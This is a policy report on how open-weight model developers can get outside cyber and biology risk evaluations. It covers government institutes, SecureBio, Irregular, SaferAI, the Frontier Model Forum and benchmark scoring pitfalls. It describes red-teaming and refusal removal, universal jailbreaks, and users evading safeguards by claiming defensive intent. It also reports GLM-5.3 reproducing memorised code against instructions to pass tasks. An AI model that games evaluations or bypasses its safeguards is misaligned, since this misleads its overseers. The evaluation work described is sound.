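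Low prices make trailing models more useful to attackers too. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help a great deal if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it lacks a necessary skill, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than GLM-5.2.

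In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the software researcher and writer Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. Lambert described that month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and took the heavy workload of emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures are weak evidence about open-weight models in particular, because closed models can also find flaws.

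The argument from lag is stronger when it compares a new model with an open-weight model that specialists have already assessed. If the new model is no more capable, it probably adds little risk, because both are equally easy to strip of safeguards. In cyber security, a small developer could check this cheaply by running both models on the same public benchmarks. Each field would need its own check and an older model that had been properly assessed in that field. No government has published such an assessment in biology.

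### The missing biology measurement

Neither institute appears to have published a measurement of how much a released open-weight language model could help someone cause biological harm. The GLM-5.2 test comes closest for a model in wide use, but it measured whether the model would answer, not its knowledge. General science scores, such as those on GPQA Diamond, cannot replace such a measurement.

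UK AISI contributed to two relevant studies of other kinds of model. *Deep Ignorance* used language models built for the experiment. The protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues found that the losses from filtering were concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans. Both studies provide considerable evidence about whether filtering works, but neither measures what a person could do with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

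UK AISI does test biological ability in the strongest models overall. In December 2025, AISI reported that these models were outperforming experts with doctorates on open-ended questions, on writing laboratory protocols and on solving problems in the laboratory. It also estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind in general ability. If biology follows the general pattern, the best open-weight models would have reached that level by August 2026. This inference could be wrong in either direction, because developers may have filtered biology out of the training data or a model may have learned it unusually well.

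The gap has understandable causes, such as the shortage of experts and the danger of publishing test material. CAISI's mandate to compare American and Chinese models may also lead it to favour tests that produce simple rankings. The institutes may have biology results that they share only with officials. But they could publish their conclusions while keeping the questions secret. CAISI already does this in cyber security, where it uses private benchmarks and publishes how a model compares with others. In biology, it could state which closed model an open-weight model, with its refusals removed, most resembles, and whether experts thought the difference from earlier open-weight models was important.

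## Paid and unpaid tests by outside evaluators

Neither government institute has filled the gap in biology for open-weight language models, so a developer that wants a specialist's opinion has to look elsewhere. It can commission a test, which here means arranging one with an outside evaluator, whether or not it pays. It can then use the results to change the model before anyone downloads it. Outsiders also test models on their own initiative, which requires nobody's permission, but they usually do so after release and without the developer's help. For open weights, these tests nearly always come too late to change the model.

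### What OpenAI got from SecureBio

SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped test gpt-oss, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026. OpenAI has specialists of its own and the model is closed, so the case is a guide to the best service available, which smaller developers may not get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
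| 26 October | SecureBio got access to the model |
| 30 October | It gave OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio published a summary |

OpenAI received the first findings 18 days before the launch, which left time to change the model and have SecureBio test it again. Moonshot had only four days between the government results on Kimi K3 and the model's release.

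OpenAI protects the model in two layers. It trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, and it runs separate classifiers that block such requests even if the model would have answered. SecureBio tested the same underlying model in several versions:

- with all the protections that customers would meet
- with the classifiers switched off, so that only the trained refusals remained
- with neither layer, in a version that OpenAI did not release

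SecureBio could measure what the model was able to do with both layers removed, and see whether the model would refuse on its own with only the classifiers off.

The first version without classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary customer would get. On the other knowledge tests, the model did slightly better than its predecessor on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology. SecureBio concluded that the model's biological ability was not a distinct step up from its predecessor's. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand.

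The most important finding came from SecureBio's test of whether an AI agent can get an order for a dangerous DNA sequence past screening software. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to catch such requests. The version of the new model with no protections scored 69.8%, slightly below the previous model's 72.8%. With only the classifiers off, the new model refused just 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which is safer than full compliance, but the user could apply the same method to the original sequence.

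After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that, even with the classifiers off, refused every request in the test. The classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so customers would have been protected either way. The fix restored the model's own refusals as a second safeguard, which matters if someone gets past the classifiers or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted user.

The same fault would have been more serious in an open-weight model. The classifiers don't come with the weights, so everyone who downloaded it would have had a model that almost never refused.

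The developer may not have fully fixed the problem. The updated version passed the test that had exposed it, but passing a new test would be stronger evidence, because a developer can correct the behaviour a test measures without correcting similar behaviour elsewhere.

An evaluator also can't make a developer act on its findings. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an earlier OpenAI model that refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts, so its mistakes were mostly answers to prompts it should have refused.

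### Keeping a paid evaluator independent

SecureBio has published terms intended to prevent developers from getting favourable results by paying for their own tests. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it promises to disclose in each public report which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. The developer can read the report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it has no right to remove unfavourable findings.

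To protect its questions, SecureBio gives developers summary statistics without the answers and forbids them to train on any part of the tests. It also keeps some tasks to itself and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks was probably trained on them.

These terms follow AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. They are the evaluator's promises about its own conduct, but some are easy to check. For example, SecureBio says it will state publicly when it had too little access to judge a model properly, and a reader can compare that statement with the developer's account.

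### Open-weight developers that brought in outsiders

Few developers of open-weight models are known to have arranged specialist tests before release. The clearest recent case is Reflection AI, an American company that introduced its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes third-party tests before deployment. The security firm Irregular evaluated Beam's cyber ability, and outside red-teamers spent 1,500 hours probing the model. Another firm, Gray Swan, tested how well Beam resisted attacks, whether instructions hidden in outside material could take control of it, and whether it cheated on tasks. Part of this work was a public contest that rewarded people for finding weaknesses.

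Most of this testing concerns how the model behaves under attack. Only Irregular's part is clearly a specialist assessment of one field, and it takes up at most about one page of a report of more than 150 pages. The report discusses biological weapons in a separate section but lists no biology firm among the outside evaluators, though some of the red-teamers may have covered biology.

Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but the report's table of contents has no heading for tests of altered weights.

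*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from a publicly backed Swiss project, reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus, a government body, evaluated the model's offensive cyber ability. The developers also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The report's table of risks lists the cyber evaluation as done but lists only early access for Spiez, so the table doesn't show whether the laboratory completed a test.

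Even so, approaching Spiez was sensible, because such a defence laboratory employs the biologists and chemists that a machine-learning team lacks. Other countries have similar laboratories. A university or publicly funded developer could ask the one in its own country for help, though a foreign company might be less likely to get it.

Z.ai may also belong on this list, since unnamed security partners worked on GLM-5.3 before its weights came out. All three developers found outside help with cyber security, but only the Swiss project is known to have approached an institution with biological expertise.

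### What is known about price and supply

No public price seems to exist for a specialist biological or cyber assessment of an AI model. SecureBio's terms mention costs but give no amount. No fund appears to pay for individual assessments when developers can't afford them. SecureBio sometimes takes no money, which suggests that evaluators may well offer discounts or free work privately.

At $150 an hour, an invented but plausible rate, the 1,500 hours of red-teaming on Beam would have cost $225,000. In one stage of Beam's training, Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours. Even at $4 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the older H100, that stage would have cost about $28 million, so the red-teaming would have added less than 1%. Price is therefore a poor reason for a developer that trains models on this scale to skip such testing,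 but a university group whose whole project costs $50,000 could not afford the same amount of it.

The supply of evaluators may be a harder limit. SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it took 19 days to go from first access to a final report on GPT-6.2 Astra. At those speeds, a team testing one model at a time could test about 19 to 45 models a year. Actual capacity could be higher, because a team can work on several models at once, or lower, because it must also write new tests. Both figures are far below the 500 popular open-weight models in Chae and colleagues' sample, so evaluators would have to focus on the most capable ones.

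No evaluator discussed here appears to publish a minimum size for its clients. SecureBio comes closest to setting entry requirements by asking for two versions of the model. One should be close to the planned release, including its tools and safeguards, and the other should have no safety filters or safety training. A small team could supply both. For the second, it could keep a copy of the model from before safety training or remove the refusals with software such as FAR.AI's toolkit.

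Other requirements could be harder to meet. The developer needs a nearly finished model several weeks before release and staff who can correct a fault within days. SecureBio can decline or change an evaluation without enough protections against harmful use of its tests. It also follows export-control law, which might complicate work for a Chinese company, although SecureBio does not say it has turned any away.

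### Tests of GLM-5.2 on outsiders' own initiative

Z.ai has not reported commissioning any such tests of its flagship, GLM-5.2. Two outside software companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had nonetheless tested it by 25 June, nine days after its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Irregular ran a fuller set of tests on a copy it hosted itself. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes three suites, arranged roughly from short exercises to open-ended research:

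- **Atomic Tasks** are bounded technical problems. GLM-5.2 did best here, solving three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of approach when the first attempt failed.
- **CyScenarioBench** has multi-stage attacks in which each step depends on earlier ones. GLM-5.2 solved none. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then failed to carry the attack further.
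- **FrontierCyber** asks for new research on real targets. GLM-5.2 again solved none, although it inspected source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour in ways relevant to real work.

Irregular judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as three closed models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) but less reliable. Its individual techniques were about as sophisticated as theirs, and its main weakness was sustaining a long attack. UK AISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 compared better with closed models on short tasks than on the simulated company network. The pattern is more believable because two testers found it using different material.

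Irregular's published summary doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts, so readers can't work out how much less reliable GLM-5.2 was. Solving none of 20 scenarios in ten tries each would be stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than solving none of five in one try each. The summary also doesn't report whether the model refused anything.

The intermediate results are more informative than the scores of zero. In tasks it failed, GLM-5.2 still ran code on a target, read memory it should not have seen or got into an internal network. A skilled attacker could take over at that point, so a test that scores only complete attacks can understate how much the model helps skilled attackers. Such a test better measures what the model could do for someone with no skill.

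The three scenarios that GLM-5.3 later completed for Irregular came from the same suite, CyScenarioBench. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated its work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract data. GLM-5.2 had been unable to carry an attack through to the end in this suite. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

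In the GLM-5.3 test, Irregular put flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. When it reviewed transcripts of successful runs, it found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of them, which would not have been visible from an automatic score. A model that remembers the original code can find a flaw by comparing the two versions, without analysing how the code works. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this.

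In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. A small developer that scored only the answers would have recorded these runs as successes. Memorized code might also inflate scores on public tests such as CyberGym, which uses real open-source software, though Irregular did not measure that.

### SaferAI's comparison with closed models

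SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in biology as well as cyber security. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications), according to the same report.

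SaferAI's finding is one of the few outside judgements of what a widely used open-weight model can do in biology, since CAISI tested only the model's refusals. It supports the worry that open-weight models may be close behind in biology too, but The Next Web gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how close.

Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, so the estimate that GLM-5.2 trailed Opus by a few months on cyber can't come from a complete run of that benchmark. The cyber comparison with GPT-5.5 may be more reliable. Refusals are a common problem for uninvited testers of closed models, who get the same refusals as any customer. OpenAI solved this problem for SecureBio by supplying a version without safeguards. Testers of open-weight models can make such a version themselves, so they need much less help from the developer.

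### Why the refusal results differ

SaferAI's finding of zero refusals from Z.ai's model seems hard to reconcile with the company's score in another assessment, where a company whose model never refused would be expected to do worse. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers on evidence relevant to the EU's Code of Practice. Z.ai got 62.8 points for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, behind Anthropic (85.7), OpenAI (82.4) and xAI (65.4) but ahead of Google (60.9), DeepSeek (29.2) and Mistral (9.4).

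The test material explains much of the difference:

| Tester | Model | What the testers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | No refusals |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Tasks in building exploits | No refusals |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | No refusals |
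| *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* | Z.ai's models | Direct requests for harmful help | Middling score |

Z.ai's models tend to refuse requests that state a harmful purpose and comply with those that look like technical work. This pattern appears across testers as well as between CAISI's two cyber tests. The dashboard uses HarmBench, a public set that includes direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, while SaferAI and Irregular give the models tasks to complete. The task results better indicate what a determined person would get from a model, and the responses to direct requests better indicate whether it would stop someone careless or impulsive. Even a weak excuse may be enough to avoid a refusal. Axios reported that some users got around GLM-5.2's safeguards by saying they wanted to protect their company from attack.

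Zero refusals on dual-use biology prompts is also less damning than zero refusals on plainly dangerous ones. SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, separates benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and SecureBio expects a good model to answer the benign ones and refuse the high-risk ones. The right response to a dual-use prompt is less obvious, because many of the people asking are researchers. SaferAI's result suggests that GLM-5.2 doesn't refuse even the riskier dual-use prompts, but it doesn't establish whether the model would refuse a high-risk one.

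Results also depend on how replies are scored. One of the dashboard's cyber tests, CySecBench, grades each reply on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code, so a model that gives vague or incomplete answers can score fairly well without refusing anything. In SecureBio's screening test, replies in which GPT-6.2 Astra substituted a harmless sequence counted as failures to refuse, though substituting was safer than doing what the user asked.

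How an evaluator accesses a model can also change the result, because a developer's hosted service may filter requests before they reach the model. The Next Web doesn't specify whether SaferAI tested Z.ai's own service or a downloaded copy. If SaferAI tested the service, the zero reflects worse on Z.ai, which controls the service and could have added a filter at any time. If it tested a downloaded copy, the result applies to the model anyone can run at home and doesn't measure the protections Z.ai gives its paying customers.

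*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tried to compare the two kinds of access directly by testing the model on Moonshot's service with the company's filter on, and on another company's servers with no filter. However, the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so any higher refusal rate there might be due to the filter or the reasoning.

### What a late test can still change

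Testing after release is less of a problem for a closed model. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI discovered hundreds of prompts that get past the safeguards of two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. These prompts are called universal jailbreaks because they work across many kinds of harmful request. xAI and Google can still fix their models for every user, which Z.ai can't do for GLM-5.2.

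Late results can help organisations that plan to use the model. After testing GLM-5.3, Irregular advised such organisations to check how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions. Organisations can also add their own filter, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A filter can protect a hospital or bank from its own chatbot's mistakes, but a criminal would run the model without one.

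Regulators and rival developers can also use the results, but they have to allow for the tester's interests. Irregular sells security services, and Fasano and colleagues, who found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass, work for a competitor. They report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Their finding about GLM-5.3 is plausible because the model also refused nothing in Irregular's 13 scenarios, but an evaluator with nothing to sell would be better placed to compare it with Anthropic's models.

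Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings or respond to Axios in June, and it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The outside tests may have influenced its decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights in August, but the company attributed the delay to the new model's own cyber ability.

Developers that launch a hosted service before releasing the weights give outsiders a chance to report findings in between. The gap was about two weeks for GLM-5.3 and a planned 11 days for Kimi K3. SecureBio delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days, received a corrected version after 11 days and finished its final report after 18. At that pace, an evaluator could find a serious fault during either gap, but the developer would have to postpone releasing the weights to correct it and have the correction checked.

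## Shared industry resources and public benchmarks

A developer that can't spare several weeks for an outside evaluator can still use existing work. Large AI companies pool some of what they learn about dangerous capabilities, and researchers publish tests that anyone can run. But the main industry body for this pooling has no smaller developers as members, and running a free test correctly takes care even though its scoring is automatic.

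### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which large AI companies work together on safety and security. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published open-weight models, but companies known mainly for open weights, such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are not members.

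According to a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They also need a track record on safety, including a public acknowledgement of the risks, and must be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines "frontier" broadly. A general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. GLM-5.2 probably met that standard when it came out in June 2026, because CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of a model only six months older. The best open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed ones by most estimates, so their developers should usually meet the capability requirement.

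The safety record is a bigger obstacle for companies that publish no tests of dangerous capabilities. They would need to document their safety work before getting the shared knowledge that might help them do that work. A university group with a much weaker model couldn't join at all, although its model would also be less worrying.

Rivalry between the US and China makes membership even less likely for Chinese developers. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, crediting Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models' abilities. If so, the members have little reason to admit Z.ai or Moonshot.

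### What members get and what everyone gets

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share safety information voluntarily, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the FMF's *Progress Update*.

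A collection of jailbreaks would have limited use for an open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. Information about capabilities would help more. If a Forum member had already seen cyber ability jump during post-training, as it did in GLM-5.3, a short warning might have led Z.ai to test for it earlier. Members have good reason to keep jailbreaks within a small group, but a general warning would help an attacker very little.

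The Frontier Model Forum publishes some guidance for everyone. By March 2025 it had issued briefs on risk thresholds and on how to report biological safety evaluations. Like the STREAM checklist, the reporting brief is most useful to a developer that already has biology results to report. The Forum also runs workstreams on biology and cyber security.

A Frontier Model Forum brief (May 2026) recommends learning from related fields, especially cyber security, where organisations have more experience of sharing information about threats. It also describes developers informally telling a government agency about a new capability or early results from their own tests. A developer could do this without joining the Forum, but would first have to recognise that a result was worth reporting, which is difficult without a specialist.

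The Forum lists an AI Safety Fund among its initiatives. Grants to people who write tests could help smaller developers indirectly, but it is unclear whether the fund has ever paid for an assessment of a smaller developer's model. It is also unclear whether any of these developers use the Forum's guidance. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page doesn't cite the guidance, but the company could have followed it without saying so.

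Other shared arrangements only partly fill the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum, which produced the standard that SecureBio follows, sets terms for evaluators but does not supply developers with tests. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

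Chinese developers may have their own shared arrangements, and their absence from a group of American companies isn't evidence that they don't. Z.ai found partners for GLM-5.3, but the universities and security groups named by ChinaTechNews worked on one company's model, and the account gives no indication that other developers could have used the same service.

### How an automatic score can go wrong

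Public cyber benchmarks come closest to a free replacement for outside help. In ExploitBench, for example, the browser-exploit test that CAISI used on GLM-5.2, software checks each of the 16 flags by running the attack, so nobody has to read the model's answers. The only unavoidable expenses are computing and the time of whoever sets it up.

The way a benchmark is set up can still make its results misleading. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% when Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on it, compared with 17.5% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working attacks it had written for those tasks were not submitted and earned no credit.

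The institute then changed its software to send earlier reasoning back to the model, keep new reasoning in the conversation and switch the reasoning mode on explicitly. GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1% and GLM-5.2's to 21.0%. Because the institute made all three changes at once, it could not tell which had mattered most.

The institute had reason to doubt the first score because other testers had already reported that GLM-5.3 was strong. A small developer testing its own new model might have had no such warning and could have published the 3.8% score in good faith, since people have little reason to look for mistakes in a reassuring result. Finding the fault took engineering skill rather than knowledge of browser security, so a machine-learning team could have found it by reading the logs.

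Other questions do need a security specialist. The score shows that an attack worked, but not which weakness it used. Japan's institute points out that someone has to compare the task, the submitted code and the logs to establish that. *GLM-5.3*, by the technology firm noze, gives another example from the research paper on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in open-source software. Manual review of the researchers' 759 crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

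A developer also has to choose the right benchmark. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) argues that most earlier tests, including CyberGym, count a crash as a success and so miss the harder work of turning it into control of the target. A developer that ran only CyberGym would have missed most of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, which was in building attacks rather than finding flaws.

ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can carry an attack across several machines, but Irregular's private scenarios do. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of these scenarios. The same model never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so a developer with only the public test could have underestimated it.

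### Where GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% came from

When several organisations run the same free benchmark, each result should help check the others. This seems to have happened with GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai and the two government institutes report the same ExploitBench score.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How the tester counted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 July | 21.4% | Not tested | Not stated |
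| UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 24.4% | Not tested | Not stated |
| Z.ai, August | 24.4% | 54.4% | Pooled three attempts (GLM-5.3) |
| CAISI, September | Not given | About 61% | Best of three |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt |

Z.ai probably copied the 24.4%. In July, CAISI noted that the company had reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's note on how it ran ExploitBench mentions only GLM-5.3, while its note on another test, ExploitGym, names three models that Z.ai ran. Z.ai's table also lists 32.2% for Kimi K3, the same score Shen had reported from the government test three weeks earlier.

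Two exact matches would be unlikely by chance. If a repeat test usually landed within a point or so of the original, it might match to one decimal place about one time in 20, and both models would match about one time in 400. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributes the comparisons on Z.ai's page to Z.ai, but Z.ai's notes credit outside companies with two of them. Z.ai could clear this up by saying where the figure came from.

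If Z.ai did copy the score, the match between the two figures does not confirm it, because both come from one measurement. Copying it would show that Z.ai was willing to use the governments' figure without disputing it. That is mildly reassuring about the figure, though a low score for the old model also made the new one look better.

Copying would also make Z.ai's comparison between its two models less exact. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and pooled every flag the model captured over three attempts. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's public leaderboard averages the attempts instead. Suppose a model captures four of 16 flags on one attempt, two of those on another and none on the third. The average is two flags, or 12.5%, but pooling gives four, or 25%.

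The software around the model can affect its score as much as the counting does. Lee and Brumley list GPT-5.5 at 29% to 41% on a June copy of the leaderboard, depending on whether the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool and whether the software prompted it to continue when it stalled. Mythos Preview scored 68% or 69% on that leaderboard but 57.2% in CAISI's version of the test. These differences are much larger than the three points between GLM-5.2's two government scores.

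Even so, Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score seems correct. Japan's institute tested both models the same way and found that GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high.

The institutes have not explained why GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% within a week. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because CAISI gave a margin of 0.9 points either side of its first score. According to 日本時事新聞, CAISI took the best of three attempts when it later tested GLM-5.3. If CAISI averaged the attempts in its own test of GLM-5.2, and CAISI and UK AISI then took the best of three in their joint test, the score would have risen with no change in the model. This is a guess, and other differences in the set-up could have had the same effect.

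The close match between CAISI's 21.4% and the Japanese institute's 21.0% is better evidence than the two identical scores, because each organisation ran the test itself. It would be stronger if the Japanese institute had fixed its settings before seeing any results. But even two fully independent tests would show only that the testers measured the same thing consistently. Both tests used the same 41 known flaws, and descriptions of some may have been in a model's training data. Matching scores wouldn't expose that problem or show how much the model would help a real attacker.

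### Which biological tests a developer can use

Free tests are scarcer and less informative in biology. Anyone can run the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice set in FAR.AI's toolkit, and score it automatically. But the largest Llama 3 model answered most of its biology questions correctly, so the test can do little to distinguish between strong models, and newer models' training data may have included the questions.

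The more useful question sets are restricted. CAISI describes its set of sensitive biology questions as private and has announced no way for developers to use it. Even with access, developers would need a biologist to judge whether the answers contained useful instructions, because the set's scoring ignores accuracy.

SecureBio shares some of its tests, but only under conditions it sets. A small developer that wants them needs SecureBio's cooperation, so it is in much the same position as a developer looking for an outside evaluator.

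A shared service could let more developers use restricted tests without revealing the questions, if its staff ran the model and returned only the results. This should be fairly simple for an open-weight model, since the developer could send the weights in confidence before publishing them. The service could lower the cost of expertise, but it would still need biologists to write new questions and interpret the answers.

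### Whether a score is enough to decide on release

Shared tests are the cheapest remedy. Running GLM-5.3 once through all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours, according to the Japanese institute. At that price, testing all 500 of the popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied would cost about $340,000, though most would probably cost less because they are smaller. By comparison, red-teaming Reflection's Beam alone would cost roughly $225,000 at the hourly rate assumed earlier.

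Specialists also have to write a benchmark only once. Outside evaluators have time to test only a small share of the 500 models, so most of the models would probably go untested without a shared benchmark.

A developer needs a threat model as well as a benchmark score to decide whether to release a model. On ExploitBench, for example, GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of the 41 flaws, and GLM-5.2 on none. A manager who wanted to publish GLM-5.3's weights could correctly point out that the test uses the browser's JavaScript engine without a complete browser's other defences, and includes only flaws that developers have already fixed. Another manager who wanted to wait could reply, also correctly, that the model built eight high-level attacks, at an average cost of about $17 per task.

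A low score in one set-up doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks the ability being tested. Japan's institute warns that people who run such a model can give it different tools, more information and more attempts. To use the score, the managers would need a threat model and an agreed result that would delay the release.

Benchmarks are still worth sharing, even though this objection is right about what they can decide. Specialists could share threat models too. For example, security experts could describe a criminal with little skill and $1,000 to spend, choose the tests that best represent what that person would attempt, and agree on a score at which developers should hold back the weights. A small developer would then only have to run the tests properly and compare its result with that score, which is much easier than inventing the standard. The experts would need to revise the standard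 often, given that GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2.

In cyber security, that would probably give a small developer most of what it needs for a first judgement, and the developer could reserve outside specialists for models near the agreed limit. In biology, the developer would still have to find someone with access to the restricted tests and the knowledge to interpret the answers.

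## Which developers government programmes and laws cover

On 1 August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. This framework, the newest American programme, covers only cyber security, so it wouldn't help a developer that lacks biological expertise. It also reportedly exempts open-weight models. Laws in the European Union, California and New York do cover open-weight models, but their main duties depend on how much computing power a developer used or how much it earns.

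### How the American framework works

The framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, several agencies develop a classified set of cyber tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it chooses with the government. These partners use the model to protect critical infrastructure before its wider release.

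The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, had argued for voluntary terms and a shorter window, while others pushed for compulsory testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had a window of 14 to 90 days, according to a Verge story reposted in techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

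Thirty days should be enough for a useful test in one field, since SecureBio needed 19 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, report a fault and check the correction. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer officials three days and still count as taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the framework could miss risks: the review could be too short, major developers could decline to take part, or the criteria for covered models could be too narrow.

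The order does not address biological risk, and it gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. Even a developer whose model qualifies would therefore get no biology assessment under the order, although CAISI might provide one under a separate agreement.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The order doesn't mention open weights either. The exemption became known after officials discussed the finished framework with technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework applied only to closed American models with leading cyber abilities. Three people familiar with the policy separately told POLITICO that it would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI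 vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the government has not published the framework's text. The exemption is probably real, since the reports agree on it, but its exact wording could matter. For example, a company might sell a model as a hosted service for two weeks before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did, and neither report explains whether the model would count as closed during those weeks.

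The exemption depends on how a company releases its model, not on the company's size. Ramkumar names Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, as a developer that would be exempt. A small company with a closed model that was exceptionally good at hacking would be covered. In practice the framework mostly concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it because their models were not clearly at the leading edge.

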